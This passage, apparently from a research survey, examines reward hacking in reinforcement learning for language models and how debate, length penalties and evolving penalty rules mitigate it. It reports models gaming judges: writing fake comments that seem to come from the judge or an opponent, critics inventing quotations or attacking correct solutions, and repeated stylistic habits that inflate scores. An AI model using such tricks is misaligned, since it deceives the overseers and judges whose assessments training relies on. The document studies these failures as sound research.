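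The designer can also fade the bonus out. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) discusses Kimi K2.5, a system in which one model assigns work to several sub-agents. Its training adds rewards for the time saved by working in parallel and for sub-agents that finish their work. Both rewards fade to zero, so by the end the model earns no extra reward for starting needless sub-agents. The public description of the system includes no experiments showing how serious this problem was or how much the fading helped.

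### Penalties and early surrender

A learner cannot accumulate reward from a rule that only subtracts points. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) uses such a rule for agents that carry out tasks through a command line. Another part of its reward favours good working habits, such as repeatedly fixing an error and trying again, and relies partly on a language model to recognise them. An agent could earn this part by running the same test several times without fixing anything. *Lean4AgenticRL* therefore adds a reward of −1 for each step that matches a list of suspect patterns, including immediate repetition and commands that do nothing, and 0 for all other steps. Programs check for these patterns, so the agent has no second language model to mislead. *Lean4AgenticRL* reports that this largely prevents the most common exploits.

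*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar choice for agents in simulated households. One agent moved back and forth between a fridge and a microwave without completing its task. It was ignoring what it observed, so this was not necessarily reward hacking. The designers penalised every step that led to an observation from earlier in the same episode, rather than rewarding new observations.

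The two approaches are closely related. Suppose an episode has T steps and D different observations, and each repeat costs 1. The total penalty is T − D, so the agent receives

−(T − D) = D − T

This equals a bonus of 1 for each new observation minus a penalty of 1 for every step. A step that brings a new observation therefore adds no reward overall, so the agent cannot gain by wandering. But once there is nothing new to see, each further step lowers its reward by 1, even if it has to go back to the fridge to finish the task.

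A penalty for each turn can lead players to concede early. Suppose each player in the ten-point game loses 1 point for every turn it takes. On turn 2, B can accept A's offer of 4 points or hold out until turn 6 for an even split. Accepting now gives B 4 − 1 = 3. Holding out gives it 5 − 3 = 2, because it has to take two more turns. B therefore accepts 4 points instead of 5, and would accept any share above 3.

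For a penalty of c per turn, a player prefers x points now to y points after k more of its own turns whenever

x > y − kc

The penalty is harmless if it is smaller than the gain from waiting divided by the number of extra turns, which in this example is half a point per turn. The designer rarely knows the gain or the number of extra turns in advance, and in self-play both can change as the opponent learns.

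The problem would be worse if players could quit and receive no payoff. A player that expected only 1 point after three turns would end up with −2, but leaving on its first turn would give it −1. None of the agent studies above reports a clear case of early surrender, so this risk is inferred mainly from arithmetic. The closest experimental result comes from the student wargame, where penalties for losses and costly actions made the players passive.

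### When both copies profit

Self-play adds a further risk when both copies collect a bonus, because each may have no reason to stop the other from exploiting it. In a zero-sum game, if one copy finds an unfair trick, the other can increase its own reward by learning to counter it.

Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and each player also receives 0.05 for every correctly formatted turn, the same format bonus MARSHAL uses. Each player collects 0.5 in bonuses over 10 turns and 2 over 40, which is more than a win is worth. A player that can win on its tenth turn would receive 1.5 by doing so. If it instead lets the game run to 40 turns each and then has an even chance of winning, it averages 2. Its opponent also gains from the longer game, since it would otherwise lose.

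The result of this game is still zero-sum, but the total reward is not. After n turns each, the players have received a combined 0.1n, and both can earn more by continuing. The size of the risk depends on the game. In tic-tac-toe, no player takes more than five turns, so a player's bonus cannot exceed 0.25.

The two copies can learn to stall without planning it together. Suppose most training games in the ten-point game end with an even split on turn 2, so each role averages 6, including the bonus of 1 per turn. By chance, one game runs to turn 6 and ends in the same split, so both players receive 8. If the program subtracts the average for each role, as SPIRAL does, all six messages get an advantage of about +2. Because both players share the same parameters, the update makes stalling more likely in both roles at once. As more games run to turn 6, the averages rise towards 8. A quick settlement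 then gets an advantage of about −2, and training makes it less likely.

The designer could subtract each player's bonus from the other's score, so that a player gains 1 point for its own turn and loses 1 for its opponent's. An even split on turn 2, 4 or 6 then leaves each player with 5 points, and the pair no longer gains by prolonging the game. The players still have a reason to compete for the last turn, because if A accepts an even split on turn 3, it has taken one more turn than B and ends with 6 points to B's 4.

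### Play that decays into nonsense

Keeping the rewards zero-sum does not guarantee useful play either. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025), one Llama model with 3 billion parameters plays both a Challenger, which writes requests, and a Solver, which answers them. A separate reward model scores several answers to each request. The Solver is rewarded for higher scores, and the Challenger receives the negative of the average score, so it learns to write requests that the Solver handles badly.

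A request can be hard for the Solver without being useful. Kuba and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far from the original model, partly to stop the Challenger from producing meaningless text. In some experiments, self-play still eventually turned into what they call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the Solver often learned to answer most requests in Python, even when this clearly didn't help.

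They responded by adding a quality score to both players' rewards. The original model, which does not change during training, awards up to 7 points for each exchange. It considers whether the request is clear, for example, and whether the answer is useful and well organised. If R is the reward model's score and Q is the quality score, the players' average rewards are

Solver: R + Q

Challenger: −R + Q

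The two copies' rewards sum to 2Q, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Both copies now gain when Q rises, just as both gain from extra turns under a turn bonus, but here the designers want Q to rise.

The change can also lead the Challenger to make easier requests. Suppose a confusing request leads to R = 2 and Q = 3, while a clear and easier one leads to R = 5 and Q = 7. Without the quality score, the Challenger's reward is −2 for the confusing request and −5 for the clear one. Adding the score changes these rewards to 1 and 2, so the clear request now earns more. How strongly the score favours easy requests depends on the scale of Q relative to R.

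Kuba and colleagues report that with the quality score, they could continue training effectively indefinitely. They also tested the trained models on AlpacaEval, a set of instructions, using GPT-4o to compare the trained models' answers with the original model's. Against itself, the original model would win about a third of these comparisons and tie or lose the rest.

| Starting point for self-play | Win rate of ordinary GRPO training on existing instructions | Win rate after zero-sum self-play | Win rate after self-play with the quality score |
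|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.9% | 40.1% | 40.6% |
| Model already trained with GRPO | 40.9% | 40.0% | 43.1% |

When self-play started from the original model, the quality score made almost no difference. It mattered more when self-play followed GRPO training, where zero-sum play slightly lowered the win rate and play with the quality score raised it. Most of that gain came from conversational questions. The win rate on the benchmark's Vicuna section rose from 28.7% to 46.3%, but results on the Koala section got worse. Kuba and colleagues suggest that the Challenger's tidy, structured requests don't match the Koala questions well.

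These comparisons do not show whether the quality score stops the Python habit, because the habit appeared with an earlier reward model and the comparisons used a different one that Kuba and colleagues had found more reliable. The change of reward model may have prevented some of the nonsense by itself. The requests also did not necessarily become more sensible as they became harder. In the published samples, the Challenger produced a question about classroom teaching methods after 500 training iterations. After 1,000, it produced a request for instructions for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank.

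## How learners exploit the judge, and what has been tried against it

The quality score that Kuba and colleagues added to their self-play comes from a language model, and such judges make mistakes. An answer may score well because it is good or because it has a feature the judge overrates, such as a confident tone. Training reinforces the answer in either case, so a learner can come to exploit the judge's mistakes without any information about the judge.

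Suppose a model can answer mathematics questions in two styles and gets a reward of 1 whenever the judge accepts its answer.

| Style | Answers that are correct | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful working | 70% | 90% | 20% | 0.69 |
| Confident assertion | 60% | 95% | 70% | 0.85 |

Training makes the model assert things more confidently. Its reward rises by 0.16 while its accuracy falls by 10 percentage points, which also meets the formal definition of reward hacking.

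Accuracy usually rises at first, because an untrained model makes many mistakes and correcting them raises both reward and accuracy. Once the easy corrections run out, more of the remaining reward comes from exploiting the judge's errors. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues that found this pattern with learned reward models. Past a certain point, further training against such a model lowered the score from a more trusted one.

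Self-play pipelines often use a judge that has no answer key and sees only the answer it is assessing. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that such a judge's verdicts do not reliably track correctness, and that this problem is structural.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on competition mathematics using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model supplies the reward. A weaker model served as the judge, and they used the true answers only to measure accuracy. The judge's reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell.

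The model had learned to write comments that seemed to come from the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments after 30% of training, and nearly all did after 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. In one problem, the model had to count the orders in which a secretary could type letters after lunch, always taking the top letter from a pile. It answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 would always come first. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 may arrive later or may already have been typed. The solution included remarks that the opponent could find no flaws, although this version of the training had no opponent. The judge repeated the argument and accepted it.

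Tricks like these also work on new questions. When Kenton and colleagues based the reward on true answers, the model earned much more reward on its training questions than on held-out ones. When they based it on the judge, the difference was much smaller. They suggest that a judge makes similar errors on all questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to the question. If so, training on a few questions where the judge is easy to mislead could teach the model a habit that it uses on all questions.

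### An opponent who points out errors

In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training models through debate, with one copy of a model attacking what another defends. In the example above, suppose a critic's objections cut the share of confident wrong answers that the judge accepts from 70% to 25%. Confident assertion then earns 0.67 on average, slightly less than careful working, so training favours the more accurate style.

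In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested the idea on multiple-choice questions about short stories. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model defended different answers. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts, could read only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. To divide credit between turns, the program sampled two speeches at each of a debater's turns, continued the debate from both, and scored each speech by the average of the results that followed.

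The judge chose the right answer 4 percentage points more often after debate training. It did not become more accurate when the researchers trained a model to persuade it with no opponent. The trained debaters quoted about twice as much of the story as before, while the lone persuader quoted less and repeated itself more.

The debaters' rebuttals seem to have contributed little. The judge was right in 77% of debates, compared with 75% of cases when it saw arguments for both answers from models that had not read each other's work, and 68% when it saw only one side. Single-turn debates, which leave no room for rebuttal, were also as accurate as two-turn debates. Debate probably helped mainly by letting the judge compare the evidence for both answers.

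Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater its answer, so one debater always had to defend a wrong answer. The experiment therefore measured whether debate helps a judge, not whether it teaches a model to give better answers.

### Debate as training for the answer

Kenton and colleagues let the model choose its own answer. A generator writes a solution, a critic replies to it, and a judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. The generator and critic can reason privately before they write. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both of these roles with the same weights. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stays fixed throughout training and gets about two-thirds of the problems right when it solves them itself. The model being trained starts slightly below that level and soon passes it.

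The judge votes eight separate times on each rollout. If six votes favour the generator, it receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. Apart from penalties, the rewards add up to 1, so the game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game. To train a turn, the program keeps the preceding text fixed, samples several versions of that turn and plays each to the end. About half of each batch trains the generator and half trains the critic.

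To track the judge's quality, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well its verdicts match the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The judge accepts TP correct answers and FP wrong ones, and rejects TN wrong answers and FN correct ones. The MCC is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Among 100 careful answers in the earlier example, the judge accepts 63 of the 70 correct ones and 6 of the 30 wrong ones, so the MCC is 0.69. For the confident style the MCC is only 0.34, even though the judge gives that style more reward.

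The judge's MCC fell steadily in the single-player baseline but remained stable for much longer with debate. The table gives the best accuracy each method reached on held-out questions.

| Source of reward | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Training with true answers beat the baseline by 4.7 percentage points, and debate beat it by 2.1, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap. That gap is between two trained models, the baseline and the one trained with true answers, and both had improved on the starting model.

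The 45% is uncertain because the comparison used three baseline runs, four debate runs and only one run with true answers. The share would have been 37% if that one run had peaked a percentage point higher, and 57% if it had peaked a point lower. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same question as independent.

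After the peak, the baseline's accuracy declined, while the debate model's stayed close to its best. This difference matters more in practice, because a designer without the true answers cannot see the peak and so does not know when to stop training. Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the generator and partly because training two roles together required a learning rate four times lower.

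Debate training also overcame a prompt telling the generator to give a convincing wrong answer. The generator followed the prompt at first, but training raised its accuracy to about the same peak as before. This was a mild test, since a prompt is easier to overcome than a habit the model has already learned.

Two single-player alternatives did worse than the baseline. One showed the judge two solutions and rewarded whichever the judge preferred, which led to faster reward hacking. The other made the model write short numbered steps, which lowered its peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper.

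### A weaker judge and an extra turn

A judge that can solve the problem itself depends less on the debate, so Kenton and colleagues weakened theirs by removing its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. With no critic, the model quickly learned to exploit the judge. A critic slowed the decline, and a rebuttal from the generator slowed it further.

The weak judge with a rebuttal led to nearly the same accuracy as the standard judge with only a critique. The weak judge's MCC started lower but fell at about the same rate. Preliminary experiments showed no benefit from adding a rebuttal with the standard judge, perhaps because the critique alone had kept its MCC stable.

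Despite these more encouraging figures, the extra turn for a rebuttal did not teach either player to argue honestly. Against the weak judge, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the generator had misread the question. The generator used capitals in its rebuttal and accused the critic in return. The judge did focus more on the mathematics when it saw a rebuttal.

### Whether the critic has to learn

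In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues also tried critics that did not learn. These critics did no better than the baseline, so the researchers concluded that the critic has to train alongside the generator.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found no such need in a test that used less compute and did not change the model's weights. It sampled 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then calculated what would happen if each player could pick its best out of several attempts. The problems covered programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles. Picking solutions only by the judge's score lowered accuracy in programming and proofs. A single unselected critique largely prevented this, and choosing the most damaging critique instead made no measurable difference.

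The two results may be compatible. Choosing the best of ten solutions applies far less optimization pressure than thousands of training updates, which can teach a generator what a fixed critic always misses. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a stronger critic may help only after the generator starts exploiting the weaker one. Its main test also used just 28 selected questions, too few to detect a small benefit.

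### What happens without word limits

All these debate results depend on limiting how much the critic can write. When Kenton and colleagues removed the limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every question, because the judge favoured long replies. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that the generator's accuracy then collapsed. If the critic wins nearly every game, correct and wrong solutions both earn close to zero, so the generator has little to learn from.

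Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. With these limits, training remained stable. They think that players in debate training exploit the judge by default when nothing restricts them. The 2.1-point gain is thus evidence only for debate with a length penalty.

The penalty is a shaping term that is not potential-based, and it changes the critic's best strategy by design. Suppose the limit is 100 words and each extra word lowers the reward by 0.002. A 400-word critique that wins 90% of the time earns 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 on average, less than the 0.5 for a 100-word critique that wins half the time. But the penalty applies to useful words too. If a subtle error takes 250 words to explain and the explanation wins 75% of the time, it earns 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45. The critic still does better with a 100-word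 complaint that wins half the time, so the judge never reads the explanation.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that the word limit may block substantive criticism and so let subtle mistakes through. How often this happened is unknown, because no experiment compared short and long critiques of the same errors. Accuracy was similar under the three limits tested, but at 150 words, the highest, the critic was already more aggressive and sometimes dominated.

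Even with limits, the critic did not become reliable. It often conceded early in training but rarely later. Some of its objections were sound. In one minimisation problem, the generator used a value for which the required solutions did not exist. The critic identified this mistake in a few sentences, and the judge rejected the answer. At other times, the critic quibbled over the wording of the question or declared in capitals that a solution contained a catastrophic flaw. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway because it earned reward only when the generator lost.

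Debate had therefore moved some of the exploitation from the generator to the critic. Brown-Cohen and Kenton can accept this because the deployed model gives users only the generator's first answer. A critic that exaggerates is still useful if the generator learns to write solutions that withstand its attacks. However, the two roles share weights, so the deployed model was also trained as a critic and exaggerated in that role. The experiment did not test whether this affects its behaviour elsewhere.

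Rewarding the critic for honesty instead is difficult. Kenton and colleagues used true answers to train a critic against fixed solutions. The critic learned to recognise which solutions were correct, but improved slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. They suggest that the judge's votes may be too noisy, or that it may not change its verdict readily enough.

### When accuracy rises and the judge gets worse

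Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), which is the research update published on the forum LessWrong as *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. Both references are therefore to the same experiments. Wells and colleagues also used a generator, a critic and mathematics problems, but their critic increasingly misled the judge during training.

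| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Private set, similar to the AIME competition | Questions from MATH, an easier public benchmark |
| Model in both roles | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B or the same Qwen model |
| Starting skill | Just below the judge's accuracy of about two-thirds | Close to the most the problems could measure |
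| Limit on a critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens |
| Generator's accuracy | Rose, then stayed near its peak | Rose |
| Judge's verdicts | Stayed about as accurate for most of training | Rejected more and more correct answers |

Wells and colleagues report that the critic learned to condemn every solution in strong language. In the longer version of their debate, the critic often agreed with the solution at first and then attacked it in the last message, when the generator could no longer reply. The weaker judge was especially easy to mislead.

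The generator's accuracy can still rise in these conditions, because training compares its answers with one another. Suppose the critic's attacks cut the judge's acceptance rate from 90% to 30% for correct answers and from 30% to 5% for wrong ones. The judge now rejects most correct answers, but a correct answer still earns 0.25 more than a wrong one on average, so the update still favours it. This advantage is down from 0.6, so noise in individual votes obscures it more.

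One of the DeepMind experiments supports this explanation. When the critic was prompted to mislead the weakened judge, the judge's verdicts got worse, but the generator still reached roughly the same accuracy as in ordinary debate. A judge's overall error rate therefore doesn't fully predict what the generator learns, because errors that lower all scores alike do less harm than errors that favour certain wrong answers.

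Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcomes mainly to starting skill. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, which they think is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Part of the rise in accuracy might therefore come from learning to work within that limit. Kenton and colleagues' own generator and critic both had more to learn about the mathematics.

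This is plausible, but the studies also differ in models, judges and the length of critiques. A critique of 768 tokens can be several times as long as those in the DeepMind experiments, where learners exploited the judge mainly by writing longer critiques. Wells and colleagues also published curves from only a single random seed. Running their set-up with a 100-word limit would show how much of the difference comes from length alone.

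### Penalties written during training

Debate trains an opponent to find the learner's tricks. A designer can instead ask a separate model to look for them and then penalise whatever it finds. Dynalize, a version of this from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), adds penalties to the score of a reward model trained on people's preferences, for tasks where no program can check the answer.

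Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores. It looks for flaws in the responses that training is reinforcing and describes each flaw as a rule that a judge could apply to a single response. A candidate rule needs examples from at least two different prompts. Another check rejects candidates that overlap with existing rules, and at most one new rule enters the list at a time. If no sampled response breaks a rule in a given step, the rule is removed. The reward for response y to input x at step t is

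r_t(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) − 0.5 × (number of active rules that y breaks)

where r_RM is the reward model's score. A smaller language model checks every response against the active rules.

This reward is responsive, unlike OMAR's quality filter, which used a fixed list of faults. Like the word limit on critics, it is meant to change which policy is best, so making it policy-invariant would defeat its purpose.

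Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on two tasks: replying to patients as a counsellor and writing stories. They measured quality with separate benchmarks, scored from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for writing.

| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Average over steps 150–200 | Reward model's score over the same steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
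| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Writing, reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

The models trained without penalties scored higher with the reward model but did worse on the benchmarks, partly because of the habits they developed. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. When one patient mentioned meeting their wife for ice cream after her dental appointment, the model trained without penalties asked what she had been like on "that first date", then offered a choice of other topics.

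The benchmark scores also come from language models. The model that wrote the penalties scored both benchmarks, so it could have favoured responses that followed its own rules. Baldo and colleagues had two other models rescore the counselling conversations and found a similar or larger advantage for Dynalize. At the end of training, the penalised model scored 0.15 above the unpenalised model's best result, but nearly half of that difference came from one of the five criteria, natural and unrepetitive wording, which many of the penalties target. No people rated the replies, and the comparison uses only one run of each method.

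### Penalties over several turns

Some habits are harmless in a single reply but become tiresome when repeated, so a reward model that sees a whole conversation might penalise them on its own. Baldo and colleagues tested this by having the model being trained write up to four replies to a simulated patient. Each rollout's reward was the average of the reward model's scores for the replies, and every reply in it received the same advantage.

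Reward hacking continued. Without penalties, the benchmark score rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising, but with penalties the benchmark score remained high. The 13 penalties from this run overlapped with the earlier ones, including rules against asking several questions at once and offering patients a menu of answers.

In this version, a rollout loses 0.5 for each rule it breaks, however many replies break it. Suppose a trick breaks one rule and adds 0.8 to the score of each reply that uses it. Using it in one of four replies raises the average score by 0.2, so after the 0.5 penalty the reward falls by 0.3. Using it in all four raises the average by 0.8, so after the same penalty the reward rises by 0.3. The penalty therefore discourages occasional use but can leave constant use worthwhile. Scores stayed high in the experiment, so this may not have happened there,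 but a designer could avoid the risk by averaging the penalties over replies too.

### Whether exploits disappear or change form

A few uncommon habits disappeared within several steps of being penalised, and the program removed the rules against them. The most common habits persisted at low rates until the end. These included telling patients what they had realised before the patients said so, asking several questions at once and opening with filler such as "Okay". At the end of training, replies broke fewer than two of the 20 rules on average, compared with more than four without penalties.

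The list of rules also suggests that habits came back in altered forms. In the counselling run, five rules added between steps 25 and 177 concern explanations the patient did not ask for. Either the model kept producing versions that the existing rules did not cover, or the overlap check failed to recognise the same habit. If the check failed, a single long explanation could break all five rules and lose 2.5 points. In the writing run, a rule against excessive length was added at step 25 and again, reworded, at step 45.

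Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model itself. They added about 15,000 pairs of replies to about 30,000 original pairs. Each new pair marked a well-scored reply with no penalised habit as better than one with such a habit. They then trained a new reward model and started again. When they used the new reward model alone, the benchmark score still rose and then fell.

They describe the 15 penalties found with the new reward model as mostly different from the originals, but at least six closely match earlier ones, including rules on stacked questions, restating what the patient said and explaining the clinical reasons for a suggestion. One new rule penalises replies so short that they seem dismissive, whereas many of the original rules targeted padding. The added pairs may therefore have made the reward model favour short replies too much. The retraining seems to have left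 some exploits in place and created at least one new one.

Other researchers also revise penalties during training. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of written scoring criteria, the earlier system DR Tulu continually adds rules against exploits that appear in training. *EvoRS* (2026) describes a training run for writing in which responses containing word-count tags and leftover template text still scored well. A model detected this, added a penalty at step 15, and adjusted it at step 20.

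To tell whether an exploit has disappeared or only changed form, a designer needs a measure hidden from the person or model writing the penalties. *EvoRS* used a fixed list of exploits for evaluation and hid it from the model that revised the reward. Such a list shows whether known exploits return, but it can miss new ones.

A judge that isn't used in training can help detect new exploits. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores responses every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. If the gap between their scores widens during training, the learner is probably exploiting the training judge. A constant gap isn't a sign of hacking, since the training judge may score every response 0.1 higher. A narrow gap is weaker evidence that there is no hacking, because both judges may miss some of the same exploits.

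Stopping revisions to the list of penalties halfway through training would be a more direct test. If the penalties had removed the exploits, quality should not fall afterward. If it did fall and new habits spread, the earlier success would have depended on constant revision. Removing the penalties one at a time would show which old habits return. Baldo and colleagues report neither test. A researcher could run both on mathematics problems like those in the debate experiments and compare the results with the true answers instead of relying on another judge.
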